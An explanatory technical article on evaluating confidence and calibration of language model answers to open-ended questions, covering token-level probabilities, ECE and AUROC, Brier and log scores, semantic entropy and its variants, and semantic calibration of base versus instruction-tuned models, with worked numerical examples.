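# Scoring Uncertainty in Free-Form Language Model Answers

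## What does it mean to score confidence when there are no answer options?

A large language model writes text piece by piece, computing a probability for each possible next piece and then picking one. When people use these models to answer questions, some of the answers are wrong but still fluent and convincing. Researchers therefore attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct, and score that number against the truth. The scoring methods come largely from weather forecasting and classification, where the possible outcomes form a known list. A free-form answer, which the model writes without being given options, has no such list. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, name three difficulties: the number of possible answers is unlimited,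 two answers with very different wording can be equally correct, and commercial providers often do not expose the model's internal probabilities.

When the question "What is the capital of France?" comes with four options (A Paris, B Rome, C London, D Madrid), the model only has to produce a letter. It might give the four letters probabilities of 0.72, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, leaving 0.20 for everything else it could write. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) follows the usual practice of ignoring everything except the letters and dividing each letter's probability by their sum. Here the sum is 0.80, so the probabilities become 0.90, 0.0625, 0.025 and 0.0125, which add up to one. The largest is the model's confidence, and its answer is correct if it matches the answer key.

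When the same question has no answer options, the model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The French capital is Paris", and there is no fixed set of options over which to normalize the probabilities. An answer matcher also has to decide whether the answer agrees with the reference. The matcher can be a string comparison, an entailment model (a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another) or a second language model, and its mistakes affect every score described below. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, uses only multiple-choice questions for these reasons and calls confidence estimation for open-ended answers "unstable and method-dependent".

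Taking the options away also changes what the question tests. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options, where guessing yields 10%. High probability on a letter can therefore reflect patterns in the options as well as knowledge. When the researchers removed the options from questions in GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, models' accuracy fell by more than 20% and their ranking changed. The researchers first had to discard more than half of the questions in their datasets, because many were too vague without the options or had several right answers.

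### How a string gets its probability

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. As Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the question and the tokens written so far, adds one token to the answer, and repeats this until it produces an end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole string s, given the question x, is the product of the steps:

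P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × P(s_N | x, s₁, …, s_N₋₁)

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. These figures could arise if the first token were "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, and every later token were practically certain. "It's Paris" would then have probability 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4. The split between 0.5 and 0.4 reflects only how the model begins the sentence, so using 0.5 as its confidence in Paris would be too low. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.9, and the paper builds semantic entropy, an uncertainty measure over meanings, on sums of this kind.

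Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the effect in *Surface Form Competition*. In their example, GPT-3 is asked which nation in North America has the most people. When the options are "USA" and "Canada", it gives "USA" the higher probability. When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because "U.S. of A." is an unlikely string whatever it means. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the total probability of all synonyms of a listed answer minus the probability of the listed wording, which for "Paris" above is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. According to the paper, the competition cannot change which option wins as long as the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. The winning option's probability can still be too low, however, and that probability is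 the quantity at issue here.

Length also distorts an answer's probability as a measure of confidence. If every token has probability 0.95, a five-token answer gets 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 and a twenty-token answer gets 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, even though the extra tokens may only make the answer more polite. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives 0.95 for both answers. Kuhn and colleagues remark that this has so far had little theoretical justification, and the result is no longer the probability of any event. Listing every possible wording of an answer and adding up the probabilities is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens.

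Even a perfect sum over all wordings of an answer would give the probability that the model writes that answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. A model can write the same wrong answer every time, so Wang and colleagues call the share of answers with the most common meaning a measure of agreement, not correctness. Estimated confidence can also be too low when a question has several right answers, such as "Name a city in France". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives an example in which variation among correct answers alone lowers the estimate to 0.3.

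### Three objects to score

The simplest thing to score is one answer with one probability, such as "Paris, 0.9". Most of the research uses this format, which requires the answer matcher to judge only one answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a complete distribution over answers can be more useful, but they consider it generally impractical to list and score every possible answer when a model reasons at length before each one.

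A distribution over several answers might read "Paris 0.85, Lyon 0.10, anything else 0.05". Unlike a single 0.85 for Paris, it shows how the remaining probability is divided. The matcher must also check that the listed answers differ in meaning, as well as whether one of them is correct, and the distribution needs an entry for the probability of all unlisted answers.

A prediction set, such as {Paris, Lyon}, lists possible answers without giving each one a probability. The probability applies to the procedure that builds the sets, which aims to include a correct answer for, say, 90% of questions. Evaluators score the procedure by its coverage (the share of questions whose set contains a correct answer) and by the size of its sets, since a long enough list would cover almost anything.

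### Calibration and discrimination

When a model gives one answer with one probability, its confidence should have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) writes this as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p, so about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its numerical level.

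The table below holds ten invented answers. The last two columns use the Brier score and the log score, which the next part defines.

| Answer | Confidence | Correct | Brier penalty | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 5 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 | −0.51 |
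| 7 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 8 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 9 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 10 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 5 of 10 | 0.196 | −0.59 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into confidence bins, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

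With ten bins of equal width, the three confidence levels in the table fall into separate bins. At 0.9, three of four answers are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. At 0.6, two of four are right, a gap of 0.10. At 0.2, neither of the two answers is right, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. This interpretation comes from diagnostic medicine, where *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) states it for a diseased and a healthy patient. The table has five right and five wrong answers, which make 25 pairs. Each of the three right answers at 0.9 has higher confidence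 than four wrong ones and ties with one, for 4.5 points. Each of the two right answers at 0.6 is higher than two, ties with two and is lower than one, for 3 points. The total is 3 × 4.5 + 2 × 3 = 19.5, so the AUROC is 19.5 / 25 = 0.78. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

The two measures can change independently. Halving every confidence in the table preserves the order, so the AUROC remains 0.78 while the ECE rises to 0.22. Giving all ten answers a confidence of 0.5 instead makes them perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because half of them are right. But the AUROC drops to 0.5, because identical confidences can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

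Terranova and colleagues tested models with and without answer options. With options, the normalised letter probabilities had a mean ECE of 0.11. Without options, they asked five models of 8 to 12 billion parameters 500 questions in each of seven languages. They used the mean token probability as confidence and had another language model judge correctness. The ECE was 0.537 and the AUROC 0.554, with 27.7% of answers right. They suggest that mean token probability tracks fluency rather than factual correctness. The comparison is rough because the figure with options averages over a larger group of models, and because the questions were written for multiple choice. Some may have been unanswerable without the options, as Chandak and colleagues found on other tests. Still, the questions are unlikely to be the only reason the AUROC was so close to 0.5.

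### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. A rule that simply awards the probability given to whatever happened rewards exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus shows this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who reports the true probability, 1/6, expects 1/6 × 1/6 + 5/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.72 points, but reporting 5% raises the expected score to 0.80, and reporting zero raises it to 0.83.

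Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007) gives the standard definition: a scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster actually believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the growth of proper scoring rules in the 1970s to work in meteorology, economics and psychology.

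The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose the answer is in truth right with probability p. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + pq² + q² − pq²
= q² − 2pq + p
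= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so the honest report is the only one that minimizes the average penalty. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The second term, p(1 − p), depends on which answer the model gave, not on the confidence it reported.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. For a reported confidence q, it is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive below q = p, zero at q = p and negative above it, so the log score is strictly proper too. With p = 0.7, the expected score is −0.61 for an honest report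 of 0.7 and −0.76 for a report of 0.9.

The Brier and log scores treat extreme probabilities differently. The worst possible Brier penalty is 1, while a wrong answer given with certainty gets a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus calculates that moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the forecast is right and lowers it by 2.3 if it is wrong. The same move increases the Brier penalty for a wrong forecast by less than 0.02.

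Both rules measure calibration and discrimination together. The forecaster who gave 0.5 to all ten answers has a Brier score of 0.25, worse than the table's 0.196, even though those uninformative forecasts have a lower ECE. For free-form answers, p is always the probability that the matcher will accept the answer, and a proper score rewards an honest estimate of that probability.

### Where the scores matter

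The most direct use of a confidence score is deciding when a person should take over. Guo and colleagues give the example of an automated diagnosis system that passes control to a doctor when the network's confidence is low. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and a referral a penalty of 2. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering is worthwhile when 10(1 − p) < 2, or p > 0.8. Applied to the table, this rule accepts the four answers at 0.9 and refers the other six, for a total penalty of 22 (10 for the one error plus 12 for the referrals). Referring all ten would have given a lower total of 20. The rule does worse because the scores are miscalibrated. Answers at 0.9 were right only three times in four, so they should have been referred too. Good discrimination cannot fix this unless someone has labelled answers from which to set a new threshold.

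Abstaining works the same way, except that no person takes over the question. In the scheme Xia and colleagues describe, the system returns "I do not know" when confidence is below the threshold.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations. Two weather services forecasting the same rain meet this condition, but two language models given the same free-form question may not, because they may write different answers and each states the probability that its own answer is right. A better average Brier score can therefore come from answering more questions correctly as well as from more reliable confidence estimates. Reporting accuracy, ECE and AUROC alongside the Brier score helps distinguish the two.

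Finally, developers can train a model on the score. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. For the other, they also subtracted a Brier penalty based on its stated confidence. The ECE was 0.37 for the first and 0.03 for the second, at nearly equal accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). This kind of training pushes a model towards whatever combination of answer and confidence gets the highest reward, whether or not the score's designers intended it.

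## How are sampled answers grouped by meaning and turned into an uncertainty measure?

One way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues developed semantic entropy for this purpose. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. It is the average of −ln p over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability p. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and ln k when k outcomes are equally likely.

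### From samples to entropy

The method starts by sampling several answers, usually ten. How much they vary depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the model samples from them. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so the answers are nearly identical. A higher temperature produces more variety but also more mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference.

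Next, an answer matcher compares the answers in pairs. Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other. Both directions are needed because a specific answer entails a vaguer one, as "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the reverse. The matcher receives each answer together with the question, since "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model trained to recognize entailment. They labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the model was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5, which they prompted to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

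The algorithm then takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing meaning cluster. If one matches, the answer joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one. Checking only one member per cluster saves many comparisons, but it assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Real matchers don't guarantee that, so the order of the answers can affect the clusters.

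Each cluster's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) ln P(c | x), where P(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} P(s | x)

In the earlier example with the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy over strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

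Farquhar and colleagues also define a version for models that do not expose token probabilities, which they call discrete semantic entropy. It takes a cluster's share of the samples as its probability, and it performed about as well in their tests. Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1:

| Meaning | Sampled wordings | Share | −share × ln(share) |
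|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "It's Sydney" (1) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. Counting the six strings separately, with shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, gives an entropy of 1.70. The extra 0.80 comes entirely from differences in wording within each cluster. If all six strings had meant Canberra, the string entropy would still have been 1.70, but the semantic entropy would have been zero.

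Each question gets a single entropy value, so "Canberra" and "Melbourne" both receive 0.90 here. A user who wants a confidence for one answer can take its cluster share, 0.6 for Canberra, though such answers may not be right 60% of the time. Because entropy is not a probability, the Brier and log scores do not apply to it directly, and studies of semantic entropy mostly report AUROC instead.

### Early results

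Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models, an openly available family from 2022, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia from memory, and CoQA, where it answers from a supplied passage. An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded a low threshold. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than entropy over strings. Counting the clusters instead gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the ten samples for each question contained an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

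Farquhar and colleagues, in a study published in *Nature*, tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 400 questions from each of five datasets. The models answered in full sentences and received no supporting passages, because with passages they made too few mistakes to study. The researchers judged correctness using one extra answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. These results are good evidence that grouping by meaning helps, but they are a poor guide to the AUROC a current model would get, because the models tested are now several generations old.

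### The disputed estimator

Sampling never reveals every possible meaning, so semantic entropy has to be an estimate. For K clusters found, Kuhn and colleagues originally used

SE(x) ≈ −(1/K) Σ_i ln P(C_i | x)

Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, object that this formula is correct only if the clusters are sampled according to their probabilities, so that likelier meanings appear more often and get more weight in the average. But the algorithm samples answers, then counts each cluster once, however many answers it contains.

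In the Australian example, the original formula gives (0.51 + 1.20 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.34, which exceeds the maximum possible entropy for three outcomes, ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Averaging over all ten draws instead gives (6 × 0.51 + 3 × 1.20 + 1 × 2.30) / 10 = 0.90, the same as the weighted sum in the table. The original formula gives rare meanings too much weight. For nine answers of "Canberra" and one of "Melbourne", it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33.

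Aichberger and colleagues switched to the weighted sum and repeated the comparison with OPT models. AUROC rose in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The gains on CoQA and TriviaQA were small, between 0.014 and 0.027. They were much larger on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. There, AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.86 for the largest model. The corrected weights may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers also found that results improved when they normalized the cluster probabilities outside the logarithm but not inside it. If the raw probabilities sum to Z, this changes the score from the entropy to the entropy minus ln Z, so it also reflects how likely the sampled answers were overall.

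Farquhar and colleagues also use the weighted sum, and they normalize the cluster probabilities to add up to one. Without that step, averaging token probabilities to correct for length can produce totals above one. For example, three answers with an average token probability of 0.95 each, all in one cluster, would give the cluster a "probability" of 2.85.

No formula can recover a meaning that the samples missed, and ten samples will miss a meaning that has probability 0.1 about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Aichberger and colleagues therefore search for alternatives deliberately. Their method finds a word that matters to the meaning of the first answer, such as "Einstein" in "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replaces it with another plausible word and lets the model finish the sentence. It then reweights the answers to correct for the forced word. On CoQA, ten answers produced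 this way contained 74% more clusters than ten ordinary samples. But the AUROC for the largest model rose from 0.767 to 0.768, so most of the additional meanings did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Graded similarity

Yes-or-no matching treats all differences alike: "apple" is as far from "Granny Smith" as it is from "house". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the clusters with a matrix of pairwise similarities, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to one. They then compute its von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics. This is the ordinary entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues λ, which describe how the matrix divides among independent directions:

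VNE(K) = −Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i

Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. For the ten Australian answers, suppose the matrix entry for any two answers is 1/10 if they share a meaning and zero otherwise. The matrix then has three blocks, its nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is again 0.90. The two measures differ when answers are partly similar. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 for unrelated answers (s = 0), 0.56 for s = 0.5 and zero for s = 1.

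The researchers connect the answers in a network, with links weighted by the entailment model's probabilities. They then use a formula from the physics of heat to spread similarity along the links, so two answers can count as related through a third. They report better results than earlier methods across 60 combinations of tasks and models.

Partial credit does not suit every question. When a question asks for the year of an event, 1998 and 1999 are close, but at most one is correct. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) objects to distance-based measures for another reason. They assign some uncertainty to ten wordings of the same answer, because the similarity between two paraphrases is usually slightly below the maximum. The paper recommends grouping equivalent answers first and measuring distances only between groups. One variant of kernel language entropy does operate on clusters.

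### Clustering without an entailment model

In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) cluster answers without an entailment test. They turn each answer, together with its question, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The K-medoids algorithm then picks K of the answers as cluster centres and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. Each centre is a real answer, so a person can read it to see what the cluster means. To choose K, the researchers discard groupings that contain a loose cluster, then balance how compact the clusters in the remaining groupings are against how far apart they lie. Across five datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters, they report AUROC values competitive with entailment-based clustering.

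Unlike the original method, this one needs answers already marked right or wrong, because the researchers tune the clustering thresholds to maximize AUROC for each model and dataset. The search also starts at two clusters unless all the embeddings are practically identical. Ten different wordings of "Canberra" would therefore end up in at least two clusters and get a positive entropy, which is the error semantic entropy was meant to remove.

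### Matching the fact in question

Matching errors can change the result a lot. If the matcher splits the six Canberra answers into groups of four and two because of their wording, the entropy in the example rises from 0.90 to 1.28. If it merges Canberra with Sydney, the entropy drops to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The matcher put the year and the full date in separate clusters, so the method wrongly classified a consistent answer as uncertain.

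Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common matchers on 1,000 pairs of answers for each type of comparison:

| Matcher | Answers compared | Desired similarity | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose embeddings | A correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed | Low | 0.91 |
| The model's own activations | Contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital" | Low | 0.87 |
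| Entailment model | Two correct answers of very different length | High | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | High | 0.27 |

Embeddings mainly reflect topic and wording, so they tend to group together answers that differ on the fact the question asks for, whereas entailment models tend to separate answers that agree on it.

To fix this, Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder, a model that produces embeddings, to focus on that fact. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and had another language model mark them right or wrong. Each training example contains two right answers and one wrong answer to the same question. Training penalizes the encoder unless the first right answer is at least 0.2 more similar to the second than to the wrong one. All three answers share a topic and often a sentence structure, so the encoder has to rely on the fact to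 tell them apart. When the researchers took the wrong answers from other questions instead, the AUROC of one uncertainty measure built on the encoder fell from 0.759 to 0.705.

The researchers then replaced the original matcher in existing uncertainty measures with the encoder, keeping the rest of each method. They tested 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of which involved questions about images. Mean AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726 for semantic entropy, from 0.612 to 0.724 for its count-based version, and from 0.677 to 0.756 for kernel language entropy. Across all measures, 120 of 126 comparisons improved. Kernel language entropy's lead over semantic entropy shrank from 0.067 to 0.030, which suggests that graded similarity had partly been making up for a poor matcher.

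The benefit of a better matcher depends on the one it replaces. Semantic entropy with an entailment model scored 0.577 on TriviaQA in this study, far below the 0.83 that Kuhn and colleagues found on the same dataset with different models and a different test of correctness. The main results do not include a comparison with a prompted language model as the matcher, such as the GPT-3.5 used in the *Nature* study, so the improvement over that approach could be smaller. The training data also rest on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for a request such as "Name a city in France".

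### Predicting entropy from a single answer

Sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid most of this computation by using the model's hidden states, the activations it computes while processing text. For each training question, they sample ten answers, compute the count-based entropy and label it high or low. They then train a logistic regression probe to predict the label from the hidden state of one answer. The probe's AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. It was only slightly lower when the probe used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

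The researchers tested whether the probe was relying on a coincidence by giving Llama-2-7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data contained no passages.

Kossen and colleagues also compared their entropy probes with probes trained directly on whether answers were right. The two detected wrong answers about equally well on datasets used in training. On new datasets, the entropy probes had a higher AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The researchers suggest one reason could be that entropy is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on facts outside it. The entropy probes still did not perform as well as semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

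### When the model repeats the same wrong answer

If all ten samples say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, they form one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten samples giving the correct answer, Canberra, also score 0. Matching answers by meaning more accurately wouldn't change either score, because the answers in each set agree. Hoche and colleagues' encoder gave a similarity of 0.980 to two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France, and 0.975 when Paris replaced Madrid.

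Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For instance, a model asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets may correctly answer KRAS G12C in one sample and answer KRAS G12D in another. They do not aim to detect misconceptions learned from training data or systematic reasoning errors, but they still counted these as errors in their tests. Because semantic entropy still did well, they inferred that confabulations made up a large part of the mistakes of the models they studied.

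*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) isolates the remaining errors. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and fifteen random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors, compared with 0.88 on other errors, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). The low figure follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy. No correct answer can score lower, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 when the same samples and matcher are used to identify these errors and to compute entropy.

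How much this matters in practice depends on how common such errors are. The 2025 study found that they were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* found that models make more consistent errors when they reason before answering. These findings cast doubt on whether confabulations still account for as large a share of errors as they did in the models tested in the *Nature* study.

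Questions that target popular misconceptions should show the problem clearly. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, with an AUROC of 0.58. Aichberger and colleagues obtained much higher AUROCs, 0.78 to 0.90, on the same dataset with the corrected formula and ordinary sampling. The studies differ in their scoring details, so this comparison does not settle how well the method works on misconceptions.

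Catching an error that a model repeats across samples requires information from outside those samples. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes of the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, though Kossen and colleagues' results suggest that probes trained on correctness can lose accuracy on new kinds of questions. Another approach is to compare several models. *CoE* (2026) points out that models may each have low semantic entropy but give different answers from one another, which no single model's entropy can reveal. Comparing models will not catch the error if they have all learned the same misconception, because they will agree on the wrong answer.

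## Do the shares of sampled answers match how often they are right?

If 70% of the sampled answers from a model trained only to predict text fall in one meaning cluster, the chance that this answer is right is often close to 70%. The match is usually not this close for the chatbots most people use.

### Defining semantic calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, turn this hope into a definition. For each question x, add up the probabilities of all strings in each meaning cluster, as for semantic entropy. The cluster with the highest total is the model's leading answer, and that total is its semantic confidence, conf(x). A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if

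P(leading answer is correct | conf(x) = p) = p for every p.

The definition covers only the leading cluster. In the Australian example it applies to Canberra's 0.6, but promises nothing about Sydney's 0.3.

Researchers estimate a model's confidence from the share of samples that give its most common answer, but this estimate is too high on average. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.5, one will usually lead by luck in ten samples, and the leader's share will average 0.62. With fifty samples, the average is still 0.56. Wang and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the leading answer from one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.006 to 0.020 across 15 combinations of model and dataset, so the bias explains little of the overconfidence they found.

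### Why training on words can calibrate meanings

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained to predict the next token of existing text, by minimizing the negative log score of that text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this training can also calibrate the probabilities the model gives to the meanings of its answers, even though the objective is defined only on tokens.

Take all questions on which the leading cluster has probability c, and suppose its answer is right a fraction a of the time. Now multiply the probability of every wording in that cluster by the same factor f, and divide all probabilities by cf + 1 − c so that they again add up to one. The average penalty changes by

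Δ(f) = ln(cf + 1 − c) − a ln f.

The slope of this expression is c − a at f = 1, where the probabilities are unchanged. A factor slightly below 1 therefore reduces the penalty if the model is overconfident (c > a), but no factor helps if c = a. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best factor is 0.64, which lowers the cluster's probability to 0.6 and reduces the average penalty by 0.023. The individual wordings don't affect the calculation because their probabilities all change by the same factor.

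Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its penalty. They then assume that pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Existing theorems support this assumption only in part.

A language model can't make such an adjustment by rescaling whole answers, because it writes one token at a time. To get the same effect, it must multiply each token's probability by 1 + (f − 1)g and renormalize, where g is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the leading cluster. In the earlier example, the first token was "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 80% of the time, the first two probabilities should drop to 0.44 and 0.36, and "London" should rise to 0.20. The model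 can learn this only if it can predict that "It" will lead to "It's Paris".

The argument therefore requires that the model can predict, before writing anything, how its answers will divide among meanings. The model does not need to know which meaning is correct. The questions must also resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions.

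### Testing the prediction

The researchers tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for older OpenAI models), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics). Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with a chain of thought, meaning written reasoning before the answer. The researchers drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Over 650 evaluations gave this pattern:

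| Model | Answer style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Full sentence | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought | No | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Word, phrase or sentence | No | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

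Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones. They gave more wrong answers, but the shares of their sampled answers were correspondingly lower.

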